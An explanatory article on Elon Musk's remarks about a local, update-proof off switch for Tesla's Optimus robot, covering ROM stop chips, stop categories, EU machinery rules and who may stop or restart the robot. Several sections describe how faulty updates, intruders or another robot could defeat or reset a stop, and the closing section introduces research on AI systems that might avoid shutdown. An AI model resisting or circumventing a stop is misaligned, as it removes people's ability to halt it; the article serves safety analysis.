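# Elon Musk's Proposed Local Off Switch for Tesla's Optimus Robots

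## The robot and the safety promises made at its 2021 launch

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has proposed that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, have an off switch that works on the robot itself and that nobody can change or cancel over the internet. He has described the proposal only in a few short public remarks, the earliest in April 2022, and no engineering design for it is publicly known.

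Optimus is a humanoid robot about the size of an adult. Tesla announced it in August 2021 under the name Tesla Bot, showed a walking prototype in September 2022, and began building it on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in 2026. Musk wants it to take over dangerous, repetitive or dull work, first in factories and later in homes.

### How the robot is controlled

At the launch, Musk described the robot as more or less a Tesla car's driving system in a different body. According to the transcript *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), it would have eight cameras, the "Full Self-Driving" computer from Tesla's cars, and the tools behind Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In the cars, the camera images go into neural networks, which are programs trained on examples instead of written line by line. The networks turn the images into a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, with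 the position and speed of nearby objects. Planning software then picks a path through that map and sends commands to the vehicle.

A year later, Milan Kovac of Tesla's autonomy team said that most of these components had transferred to the robot quite easily. IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022), which quoted Kovac, called this impressive but doubted that the transfer would be complete, because a car's software tries to stay well clear of every object, whereas a useful robot has to pick objects up.

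All of this computing happens on board, so cutting the internet connection would not stop a robot mid-task unless Tesla had programmed it to stop when the connection drops. Waiting for the battery to run down would not help much either, because the 2022 design had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack, which Tesla's engineers thought was enough for about a full day of work.

The software on that computer changes often. In his commentary *Tesla AI Day Highlights*, the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman described the loop Tesla uses for its cars, in which it collects driving data, labels it, retrains the networks, sends them out, and starts again. He recalled, without being certain of the figure, that Tesla retrained the whole network every week or two. Tesla sends the new version to the cars as an **over-the-air update**, a software change delivered through the internet. It began sending out version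 15 of its driver-assistance software in North America this way on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's December shareholder meeting.

Optimus will probably need updates even more than the cars do, because it still has so much to learn. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla must build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and let them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Tesla will use the data from that practice to improve the AI, and will then have to load the improved AI onto the robots.

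Anyone who can send the robot an update could, in principle, change what it does when someone tells it to stop, whether that is Tesla, an employee acting without permission, or an intruder. Intrusion is a real possibility with this kind of machine. Researchers found a flaw in several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that could have let attackers take control of them wirelessly, according to Baller Alert's *Tesla Optimus Robots Enter Production as Safety Fears Grow*, which cited IEEE Spectrum's reporting from September 2025.

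Readers need three more terms to follow Musk's proposal. **ROM**, or read-only memory, holds contents that the manufacturer fixes when making the chip and that software cannot later rewrite. An **emergency stop** is a control, commonly a large red button, that halts dangerous motion and overrides every other command. Safety rules require one on much industrial machinery. A **local stop** is any way of halting the robot that works on the robot itself and needs no network connection.

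An app that halts a robot through the maker's servers is not a local stop. A button on the robot's back is local, but an update can still disable it if ordinary rewritable software decides what the button does. Musk proposes a local stop that updates cannot affect.

### Slow enough to outrun, weak enough to overpower

Musk's first safety promise concerned the robot's speed and strength and did not include a local off switch. He made it at Tesla's AI Day on 19 August 2021, an event held mainly to recruit engineers. Most of the presentation dealt with self-driving software and a new training computer. Musk announced the robot at the end but had none to show. Instead, an actor in a body suit walked on stiffly and then danced, as Morris (2021) described in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*. Musk said that Tesla was designing the machine so that, mechanically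 and physically, "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". He hoped nobody would ever have to, "but you never know", and pointed out that people can run faster than five miles an hour.

The figures that Morris and the car site InsideEVs reported from the event were these:

| Property | Announced figure | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 8 in | 1.73 m |
| Weight | 125 lb | 57 kg |
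| Top speed | 5 mph | 8 km/h |
| Load it can carry | 45 lb | 20 kg |
| Load it can lift | 150 lb | 68 kg |

The details given at the 2021 launch describe a concept, and the robots Tesla now builds may not match them. They are still specific enough to show how the safety promise was supposed to work.

At 5 mph the robot covers about 2.2 metres per second, so an adult running twice as fast pulls away by more than two metres every second. Low speed also makes a collision milder, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A 57-kilogram robot carries about 140 joules at 5 mph, a quarter of what it would carry at 10 mph. Limiting the motors to no more force than a person can exert would let the person break free of the robot's grip or push it over.

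Such limits protect people without anyone having to reach a button or the robot having to recognise a command. If they come from the motors and gears, they also hold when the software is faulty or someone has tampered with it. Musk's phrase "at a mechanical level" suggests that kind of limit, though he did not explain how Tesla would build it. A speed cap written into software would be a much weaker protection, since an update could raise it.

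The promise covers fewer people than it seems to. Most people walk at about 3 mph, so the robot is faster than anyone who cannot run, such as a toddler or an old person with a walking frame. Someone backed into a corner cannot escape it either. The robot can lift 68 kilograms, so it can lift a child, and even a slow, weak robot can spill boiling water on one.

The safety promises also left a gap around falls. If a 57-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases roughly 450 joules, about three times the energy of the same robot walking into someone at top speed. Weaker motors would not reduce that energy. IEEE Spectrum noted that Tesla's engineers, at the 2022 showing, explained how the robot would survive a fall with only superficial damage but did not mention people nearby.

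Keeping the robot weak and slow would also limit its commercial value, since a stronger and faster one can do more jobs. Running away from the robot also does not stop it, so it could continue what it was doing near anyone still in the room.

At the 2021 event, Musk did not mention an off button, a spoken stop command, a remote shutdown or any other stop, either in his remarks on the robot or in the question session, which lasted about 50 minutes. In one answer he said Tesla should build the robot "and make sure it's safe", without saying how. Near the end, an audience member asked whether Tesla worried about AI drifting away from what humans want as it put more robots into the world. The question was a natural opening to bring up an off switch, but Musk replied that people should be worried about AI, described Tesla's own work as narrow, and said that once intelligence becomes superhuman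 "all bets are off". He first spoke of a local stop eight months later, in an April 2022 interview, when he described a stop command held in ROM. He mentioned a stop button later that year and a pause in 2023.

By then, Musk had been warning about AI for years. In 2014 he called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in 2017 he told US state governors that it was a fundamental risk to civilisation. In its coverage of the launch, the technology site Inverse connected his fears to the robot's modest strength figures, calling Musk "notoriously robot-squeamish" and treating the figures as deliberate.

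Other reporters took the remark as a joke, as unsettling, or as both. The car site The Drive found it "genuinely sinister". Morris thought Musk was trying to preempt comparisons with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and the Australian magazine WhichCar also thought he was distancing the robot from the films. Financial analysts had a different complaint. Daniel Ives of the investment firm Wedbush called the project an "absolute head-scratcher" and wanted Musk to concentrate on batteries and factories. Fridman was among the enthusiasts and looked forward to robots as companions.

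### Where Optimus stands in late 2026

The robot has taken longer than Musk expected. At the September 2022 showing, he guessed that people could order one within three years and "probably not more than five", and he put the price below $20,000. The Los Angeles Times, in *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can 'raise the roof.'* (2022), noted that he was notoriously late on deadlines. Five years from that showing is September 2027, and Tesla's current target for its first outside customers is just after that.

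Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and turned their part of the Fremont factory over to Optimus. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. Most of those robots stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection. Those used for factory work operate in closely supervised areas, on specific tasks that Tesla has programmed. Tesla plans to sell a different model, which still has to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability.

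On the October earnings call Musk said that Tesla would begin delivering to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, listed what Musk and a Tesla engineer said was unfinished:

- The hand is the hardest part of the hardware, because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear.
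- The custom gears are not yet reliable enough.
- The AI architecture still has problems, and Tesla has no large fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do.

Most of a production line meant to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, is in place, but Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that he kept to the same timetable at the meeting on 3 December, when he said a useful Optimus would be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla has also begun building a second, larger robot factory in Austin, Texas, and Musk thinks the robots could eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue, according to 凤凰网. Some people in robotics doubt that the human shape is worth the trouble, including RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory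 robots. He told CNN that people evolved their form for reasons unrelated to factory work, in a story BNN Bloomberg carried as *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026).

For now, people's safety around Optimus depends largely on Tesla's own staff and the layout of its factory. Other companies that receive the robots will lack those protections, and homes, if the robots go there, will lack them even more, since there may be no trained supervisor.

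Baller Alert quoted Musk as saying in October that Tesla has to deliver a robot that is "safe and reliable", but the example he gave, that it must not break down after a month, was about wear. A search of news coverage in December 2026 found no Tesla safety specification for Optimus that includes a stop. The search was narrow, and Tesla could well have given such a document to regulators or future customers without publishing it. The robots at Fremont may already have an emergency stop, and it would be odd if they did not, given how common the requirement is for industrial machinery. Tesla does not seem to have said publicly whether an update could disable it.

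## A stop command stored in read-only memory

Musk first described a local stop in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED. TED filmed the interview at Tesla's Austin factory on 6 April 2022 and released it eleven days later, according to Tesla North's *Watch Elon Musk’s TED Interview from Giga Texas* (2022).

While discussing robots in the home with Musk, Anderson suggested that Optimus was in one way an easier problem than a self-driving car, because a mistake at three to five miles an hour would not kill anyone. Musk agreed that this was true as long as the AI did not take over the robot and murder people in their sleep. Anderson then gave happier examples, such as taking a cup of tea to a grandmother and playing catch with the children. Musk agreed with those too, then turned to safety.

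According to the machine transcript in Muskwords' *Elon Musk* (2022), Musk said that "we need to be careful that this doesn't become a dystopian situation". He thought it would be important for the robot to have a "localized ROM chip" that nobody could update over the air. If anyone said "stop", the robot would stop. A second machine transcript, Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies*, has almost the same wording, with one extra "stop".

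Anderson replied that this sounded wise and did not ask how the chip would work. Musk then said there should be a regulatory agency for AI, as he had been saying for years. He said he did not love being regulated but thought it was important for public safety. Anderson promised to come back to the subject and asked whether most homes would have a robot by 2050.

Anderson later asked Musk what worried him most. Musk named a superintelligent AI that drifts away from what people collectively want, and said he had no "certain answer" to that risk. He suggested brain implants from his company Neuralink might help. He did not mention the ROM chip in that answer, so he may have thought of it as a modest safeguard for a household machine.

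Musk said he thought such a chip would be important, but he did not say that Tesla was building one, and he trailed off with "type of thing". Quartz made the remark sound firmer by reporting that he was "implementing" safety features. It also listed the chip and the quick deactivation commands as separate items, although in the interview the chip's purpose is to make the spoken command work. The same article said Musk believed that a human-like design would keep the AI from running amok, but the answer it quoted was about linking brains to computers, so the article is not a careful guide to the interview.

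Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quoted the remark nearly in full, under the heading "The Dystopian Scenario". It presented the idea as a sign of how much thought Musk had already put into the design, but a few spoken sentences are weak evidence of that. Neither article explained what the chip would connect to, and the value of the idea depends on that.

### From the microphone to the motors

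Tesla has not explained it either. What follows is inference from how robots of this kind generally work, and Tesla's engineers may have something else in mind. A spoken stop has to pass through four links before the robot halts:

1. A microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal.
2. A speech recogniser, which is a program trained on recordings of people talking, works out whether the signal contains the word "stop".
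3. The stop logic, a short piece of code or a simple circuit, turns a recognised "stop" into an order to halt.
4. The motor controllers, which feed current from the battery to each joint, carry out the order.

If Tesla put only the stop logic into ROM and left everything else to the robot's main computer, an update could defeat the stored command without altering it. New audio software could switch the microphone off to save power. A retrained speech recogniser could get worse at detecting the stop word in a child's speech. The main program could fail to run the code in ROM, or run it and then send the motors new commands a moment later. Motor controllers often have rewritable software too, so an update to that software could also keep the command from stopping the motors.

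A chip that does what Musk described therefore needs its own microphone, or a direct line from one that the main computer cannot mute. It needs its own processor, and its own ROM to hold the speech recogniser and the stop logic. It also needs a way to halt the motors without going through the main computer.

Engineers usually solve that last problem with a switch that lets power reach the motors only while a safety circuit keeps sending a signal. If the chip detects the word "stop", loses power or breaks, the signal ends and the switch cuts power to the motors. Many industrial motor drives have an input for this, called safe torque off. The switch would have to stay off until someone deliberately reset it. Otherwise, the robot could start moving again as soon as the person stopped talking.

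Musk described the chip in two slightly different ways. True ROM cannot be rewritten at all, while a chip that "cannot be updated over the air" might still accept new software from a technician with a cable. The second kind would let Tesla correct mistakes at a service visit, but owners would have to trust whoever updates the chip. Both kinds would block changes sent over the network, which seem to have been Musk's concern.

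### A bad update in one kitchen

Suppose Tesla sends every Optimus a faulty update one night, and the robots no longer wait when a person is in their way. The next morning, one of them is carrying a pan of hot oil towards a kitchen table where a child is sitting, and a parent says "stop".

If ordinary software handles the stop command, the same update may have broken that too, and the parent finds out only when the robot doesn't stop. Every other robot has the same defect at the same time, because they all run the same software. Tesla can send a correction, but not in the seconds the parent has, because its engineers first have to hear about the fault and find it.

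With an independent chip, the spoken stop command still works as it did when the robot left the factory, and the motors lose power. But this stops only that one robot. The neighbours have to notice that their own robot is misbehaving and say the command themselves, and nobody will if everyone is out. Halting all the robots quickly would take an order or a correction from Tesla over the network. The faulty software also remains on the stopped robot, so it could do the same thing again after a restart.

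The chip would help in the same way against deliberate attacks, such as those exploiting a flaw like the one researchers found in Unitree's robots. Makers commonly protect updates with a digital signature, a code that lets the machine check where the software came from. This keeps out a stranger's software, but a faulty update from Tesla would carry a valid signature, as would a malicious update from an employee with access to the signing system or a thief who had stolen the signing keys. A ROM chip blocks all of these updates because its contents can't be changed.

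An intruder who controlled the robot's loudspeaker could still abuse the stop command by playing "stop" repeatedly, since a chip that responds to any voice would respond to that one. There is less research on this kind of risk than on collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

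### A recogniser that nobody can correct

Storing the recogniser in ROM makes its mistakes permanent too. Tesla could correct ordinary speech software by collecting the failures, retraining the recogniser and sending out a new version, but with true ROM it would have to replace the chip in every robot. Repeating the command may not help either. A recogniser that misses "stop" because of someone's accent, a child's high voice or a noisy extractor fan will probably miss it again a second later for the same reason. If it misses one "stop" in twenty, it would therefore miss three in a row more often than the once in 8,000 attempts expected if each miss were independent.

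A more sensitive recogniser would catch more of those voices, but it would also respond to more words that sound like "stop", more television dialogue and more speech directed at pets. If each robot halted by mistake once a month, a fleet of a million would have about 33,000 false stops a day. Many owners would want to switch the feature off, and if Tesla added a setting for that, it might also let an update or an intruder disable the feature.

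A fixed recogniser is easier to test. Engineers could try it on thousands of voices before production, and the results would hold for the life of the robot, apart from the effects of microphone wear. They would have to retest ordinary speech software after every update. A button avoids speech errors altogether, but a person has to be close enough to press it.

### What "stop" means for a robot that has to balance

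In the kitchen example, cutting power to the motors makes the robot go limp, drop the hot oil and then fall over. The oil or the fall could hurt the child more than the mistake the parent was trying to prevent.

A fall in Miami in December 2025 gives some idea of what this would look like. An Optimus was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event when it knocked some of them off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that some viewers of the video thought a remote operator had been taking off a virtual-reality headset. The cause is unknown, and Tesla did not immediately reply to questions. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had told the robot to stop, so the video only shows what a fall looks like.

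IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The right-hand column shows how each applies to a two-legged robot.

| Category | What happens | Likely result for a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors ends at once | It goes limp, may drop what it is holding, and falls |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power ends | It can put down its load and kneel or sit first |
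| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and power stays on | It stands still and keeps balancing |

Under that standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Cutting the power at once works well for many machines that are bolted to the floor. Category 1 would suit a humanoid much better, but the robot needs working balance software to kneel safely. On Optimus, that software presumably runs on the main computer, which has the faulty update. Tesla could put a second, simpler balance program on the safety chip, with its own connections to the motion sensors and joints. The ROM would then hold something far more complicated than a word detector, and Tesla couldn't correct that program either.

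A timer might be a reasonable compromise. The chip would signal the main computer to make the robot kneel, then cut the power after perhaps two seconds, regardless of what the main computer had done. Usually the robot would go down gently. At worst, the faulty software would have control for two more seconds, in which a robot moving at the announced top speed would cover about four and a half metres. A shorter delay would reduce that distance but make a fall more likely.

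Musk's remark did not specify how the robot should stop, which could mean standing still, kneeling or collapsing. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), writing about factories, argues that automation teams must define in advance the approved states in which an autonomous robot may end up once it loses its authorisation to act. Kneeling is one possible state, and it leaves the robot less far to fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

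Standards bodies have not settled the matter either. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argued that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook balance and untrained users. According to The Robot Report, a study group at the engineering association IEEE has called for ways to measure stability, test methods, and standards for how a robot should behave as it falls.

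The most relevant standards project is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft as of June 2026, and the German standards body DIN lists a planned European version. The draft covers robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, but not household robots.

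A robot in a kitchen would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots in personal and commercial use. Its new edition was in the final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. So Tesla may have a dedicated standard for balancing robots in factories before it has one for homes, where a falling robot is more likely to hit a child or someone frail.

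### What machinery law already requires

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already requires much of what Musk proposed. Its safety rules apply from 20 January 2027, most of a year before Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies, so industrial Optimus robots sold in Europe would have to meet them.

According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, industry representatives wanted to postpone some of the software rules to 11 December 2027, partly because a supporting technical standard was late. The postponement does not appear to have happened. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explained that an EU law that simplified the AI rules in July 2026 kept the date of 20 January 2027, though detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines will follow by 2 August 2028. *Webinar*, an autumn 2026 notice from the Swedish research institute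 RISE, also gives the January date.

The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see, identify and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and halt the danger as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop must hold until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Users must also be able to test safety functions where applicable, which for a spoken stop could be as simple as saying the word occasionally. Tesla would probably need to fit a button as well, because a voice command isn't visible.

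The wording on additional risks is awkward for a humanoid, since a falling robot is itself a risk. Other provisions require machines to be stable enough not to overturn and forbid them to drop what they are holding. But the regulation lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include kneeling. If current technology does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the maker must get as close as possible.

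Under the heading "Protection against corruption", the regulation requires makers to identify the software that safety depends on and protect it adequately against accidental and deliberate alteration. The machine must record evidence of changes to its software, and a connection to a remote device must not create a hazard. Under another provision, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. The regulation does not require makers to give up their own ability to change the software, so signed updates and tight control over who can issue them might well satisfy these requirements.

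Storing the recogniser in ROM could make approval simpler. The regulation sets special assessment procedures for safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A recogniser in ROM arguably falls outside that group because it never changes after manufacture, though a regulator might disagree. The regulation also may not apply to a household robot at all, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a humanoid that cooks and cleans might count as one.

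Much of Musk's proposal is ordinary machine safety, since many factory emergency stops are already local. A red button wired to a simple relay contains no software, so there is nothing to update. Recognising speech requires software, but the ROM chip would make a spoken command as permanent as the wired button. More unusually, Tesla would give up its power to change the command remotely, and the command would work for anyone who spoke it, including a visitor who had never seen the robot before.

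## Who can stop the robot, and who can cancel the stop

In later remarks, Musk moved away from a voice command that anyone could use. In September 2022 he talked about a stop button or a remote control. A year later he talked about a remote or a phone, and also made a promise about Tesla's own power over the robot.

### From a button to a phone

Tesla held its second AI Day in Palo Alto on 30 September 2022. Musk had wanted to open it with the scene from *The Terminator* in which a robot crushes a skull, according to Armstrong, in *Everything we know about Optimus, the Tesla Robot*. He told the audience that Tesla had to be careful not to "go down the Terminator path", then described a way to stop the robot. Accounts of that second remark are paraphrases, and they differ:

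- Dawn's *No Terminator* (2022), a story from the news agency AFP, mentioned a stop button that "can't be tampered with".
- Armstrong described a "localized control ROM", with no connection to the internet, that can turn the robot off. Musk saw it as a stop button or remote control.
- The news agency APA, relaying a report by Teletrader, described a local stop switch that nobody can alter via the internet.
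- A reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, recalled local safeguards that are not accessible through the internet.

Unlike APA's wording, AFP's would rule out changes made by a technician in person. If the switch is not accessible through the internet at all, Tesla could not send it a stop order either. Armstrong's version is closest to the April interview, so Musk was probably repeating the ROM idea with a button or remote replacing the voice command.

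On 24 September 2023 Tesla released a video of Optimus sorting coloured blocks and holding yoga poses. A red button was visible on the back of the robot's neck as it stretched. In *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress*, Tesla Oracle assumed this was the power switch, though it also called it a pause button, and was unsure whether Tesla had meant to show it.

Musk then posted on X about stopping the robot. Streetbeat's *Tesla's Optimus Stuns With Yoga Moves* (2023) paraphrased him as saying that it would be easy to pause Optimus with a remote or a phone, with "no centralized override". Tesla Oracle went further and reported that a user's decision to switch the robot off would be final and that Tesla would not override it. Both accounts use the word "override", so Musk may have used it too.

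| Statement | How to stop the robot | Who could do it | What nobody could do from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, TED interview | Say "stop" | Anyone the robot can hear | Update the chip |
| September 2022, AI Day | Use a button or remote control | Not specified in the reports | Alter the stop |
| September 2023, post on X | Use a remote or phone; Tesla Oracle adds the button on the neck | The owner, in Tesla Oracle's account | Override the stop centrally |

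The 2023 accounts do not mention ROM, and a phone app fits badly with the earlier ROM idea. Tesla would update the app through the app stores, so one bad release could break the pause button for every owner at once.

If the phone app sends the pause command through Tesla's servers, the command will fail when the home's internet connection does, and Tesla or an intruder on its servers could block it. A direct Bluetooth or Wi-Fi link would avoid both problems. Armstrong reported that the 2022 design had wireless connectivity, so a direct link is plausible, but neither account of the 2023 post specifies one.

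The robot also needs a way to recognise the owner's phone, or any stranger with the app could pause it. Tesla cannot store the phone's identity in ROM, because it makes the chip before it knows who will own the robot. The safety chip would therefore need some rewritable memory, and anyone who could change that memory remotely could lock the owner out. To prevent this, the chip could accept a new phone only while someone holds down a button on the robot.

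A dedicated remote is simpler, since Tesla could pair it with the robot at the factory and never update it. Its radio signal could still fail, or someone could jam it. Some industrial remotes deal with this by sending a continuous signal, and the machine stops when it stops receiving the signal. In a house, a robot with this kind of remote would halt whenever its owner carried the remote out of range.

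The red button works without a radio signal, but a person has to reach it. On a robot of the height Tesla announced in 2021, the back of the neck would be roughly 1.5 metres from the floor, where a small child and many wheelchair users could not reach it. Someone in the robot's grip would have to reach around its head. It would make sense to fit several kinds of stop because they fail in different circumstances, provided each can cut power to the motors without relying on the main computer.

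### What "no central override" could mean

The phrase could mean that Tesla cannot cancel a stop made by someone near the robot, or that Tesla cannot command the robot at all.

Tesla Oracle understood Musk's remark as a promise that Tesla would not cancel a stop, which fits because he was talking about pausing the robot. Under that promise, if an owner paused the robot at 10 p.m., Tesla could not restart it at midnight to finish the washing-up or collect training data. The promise would not prevent Tesla from sending the robot instructions before the pause.

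A promise that Tesla could not command the robot at all would protect people from much more. Neither the company nor an intruder on its servers could direct a million robots at once. But Tesla could not keep that promise while sending the robots new software. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that people operated Optimus robots remotely at an event in 2024. And without a way to command its robots, Tesla could not halt them after a faulty update.

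Even under the more modest promise, an update could disable the button before anyone pressed it. The ROM chip would prevent that, but Tesla might still be able to send a "resume" command a second after the robot halts. Owners need protection against both remote changes to the stop and remote commands that cancel it.

### Many can stop it, but only someone beside it can restart it

The accounts of Musk's remarks do not say who could restart the robot. Under one possible rule, anyone in the room could stop it by voice or button, the owner by phone, and Tesla over the network. Each could act alone, but only someone beside the robot could restart it.

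If a faulty update reached the robots overnight, this arrangement would let Tesla halt all the connected ones, including those in empty houses. Each would stay stopped until a person came to restart it. A robot with no connection would not receive Tesla's order, but anyone nearby could still stop it.

An intruder on Tesla's servers could misuse the same channel to halt every connected robot. That would be expensive, and dangerous if people depended on the robots for care. Tesla could not restart the robots remotely, so someone would have to visit each one. But the intruder could not restart a robot that someone had stopped either. The rule lowers the risk of unwanted movement but raises the risk of unwanted stops.

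It is less clear whether an owner should be able to restart a robot that Tesla has halted over a dangerous fault. If owners can, some will do it before the fault is fixed. Tesla could require both its own approval and a reset by someone beside the robot. It then couldn't restart the robot alone, but it could keep the robot switched off for other reasons, such as an unpaid subscription.

The reset must also require a person. Optimus has hands, so a second robot running the same faulty software could press the first one's reset button. A physical key, or a code that the robots do not store, would make that harder.

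If anyone can stop the robot, thieves and pranksters can too. A teenager could shout "stop" at a robot carrying shopping across a road and leave it standing in traffic. A thief could halt one that was about to close a gate. The worst cases are when someone depends on the robot, for example to lift them out of a bath or bring them an inhaler. If the stop cuts power only to the motors, the robot can still call for help, but it can't finish the job.

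Tesla could let only the owner's household stop the robot. That would block most pranksters, but also a visiting grandmother or a plumber, who may be just as likely as a resident to get in the robot's way. In an ordinary home, it seems better to let anyone stop the robot, because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while failing to stop it could injure somebody. The case for this is weaker if the robot lifts patients. A stop that lowers the patient gently before cutting the power might help more in that case than restricting who can use it.

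### Little comment from experts

Commentators mostly ignored these questions. Dawn's headline mentioned the Terminator, but the AFP story below it opened with Musk's claim that the robot could one day eliminate poverty and mentioned the stop button in only part of one sentence.

The experts quoted in *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) criticised the robot's abilities and design. The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski called the demonstration "next level cringeworthy" and said the robot would be good for testing falls because it would fall a lot. Cynthia Yeung, a robotics expert, saw nothing cutting-edge in it and asked why it needed five-fingered hands when warehouse robots use two- or three-fingered grippers. Tom Ryden, who ran the startup incubator Mass Robotics, doubted that a human shape was the best way to make a robot affordable and useful.

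IEEE Spectrum quoted many of Musk's answers from the question session, but not the one about the stop. It also objected to his suggestion that Optimus could be a friend as well as a worker. Liang (2022), in *Tesla's AI Day Was a Success*, summed up the wider reaction as praise for how quickly Tesla had developed the hardware and criticism that nothing was truly novel. Dave Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, was far more enthusiastic and predicted that the robot would eventually be "wildly disruptive", but he did not mention the stop either.

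The reader of Marcus's newsletter who mentioned it was mainly arguing about whether computation alone can produce a mind. A search in December 2026 found no roboticists, security researchers or AI safety writers who had commented in detail on the 2022 or 2023 remarks about stopping the robot. That may be partly because the robot did not yet look dangerous. Three men had to carry the newer of the two 2022 prototypes onto the stage.

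### Shareholders and the "robot army"

At the 2022 event Musk also argued that Tesla's shareholders were a safeguard, because they could hold the publicly traded company to account if they thought it was behaving irresponsibly. "It's very important that I can't just do what I want," Dawn quoted him as saying. He again supported a government agency to oversee AI, according to Digital Trends' *Tesla AI Day 2022*. Another of Marcus's readers mocked the shareholder argument as an invitation to buy Tesla stock and fire Musk, and pointed out that it did nothing about the other companies developing AI.

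On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Musk asked whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". He said he wanted a strong influence over the robots, though not control, and would not feel comfortable building them without that influence. The Autopian's *Tesla's Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What's Most Important* cites a Wired report for these remarks.

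Shareholders were about to vote on a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion over ten years, which they approved that November. It would raise his stake from 13% to about 25% if Tesla met a series of targets, including delivering a million Optimus robots. That is well short of a majority, but it would make him harder to remove. If every share voted, opponents would need about 67% of the remaining shares to outvote him, up from about 57%.

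Wired called the remark Musk's "most threatening argument for a gigantic payday yet". The Autopian's writer thought nobody should have a trillion dollars or a robot army, and suspected the market for humanoids would be smaller than Tesla expected. One reader argued any robots would belong to Tesla, so Musk should be involved only as long as the company needed him. Another did not want an army of robots that answered only to Musk.

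Musk's stated worry is reasonable up to a point. Whoever runs Tesla will decide what goes into the updates for a fleet that could number in the millions, and Musk may well care who that is. But the same reasoning gives everyone else grounds to worry about Musk. In 2022 he said it was important that others could restrain him, yet in 2025 he asked for more protection from Tesla's shareholders.

The army also did not exist yet. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, where several hundred were deployed for learning.

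Musk does not seem to have connected the robot army to the off switch. Benzinga's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Reacts To Video Featuring Gun-Wielding Optimus Robot* reported that he expressed concern about scaling up the robot in December 2023, after a visual-effects channel released a computer-generated video of an Optimus with a gun. The December 2026 search found no statement by him from 2024 onwards about how people would stop Optimus, though it could easily have missed a short post or a remark in a long interview.

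A local stop would give people near a robot some protection from whoever controlled Tesla. If an executive or an intruder ordered the robots to do something harmful, anyone who noticed in time could halt a nearby robot if they could reach its button or make it hear them. The company could not then restart it. The stop would not affect who chose the robots' training, wrote their updates or decided where they worked, and it would not help if the people nearby approved of what a robot was doing.

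If only the owner's phone or remote can stop an Optimus, the promise of no central override protects a family that has bought one but not a worker in Tesla's own factory, where Tesla is the owner. The worker would be protected only if they could also use the button or a spoken command.

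## How the proposal compares with research on AI that accepts shutdown

Musk's local stop is a device outside the robot's decision-making that halts the motors regardless of the software's commands. A small field of AI research instead studies how the software itself would respond to such a device.

Researchers use **shutdownability** to mean that an AI system shuts down when told to and does not act to prevent or cause the order. **Corrigibility** is broader and also includes accepting other corrections, such as a change to the system's goals.

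None of the accounts of Musk's remarks mentions this research. He is indirectly linked to it through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which he gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges funding from the institute, but that doesn't show that Musk read the paper or had it in mind.

### Why a robot might avoid being stopped

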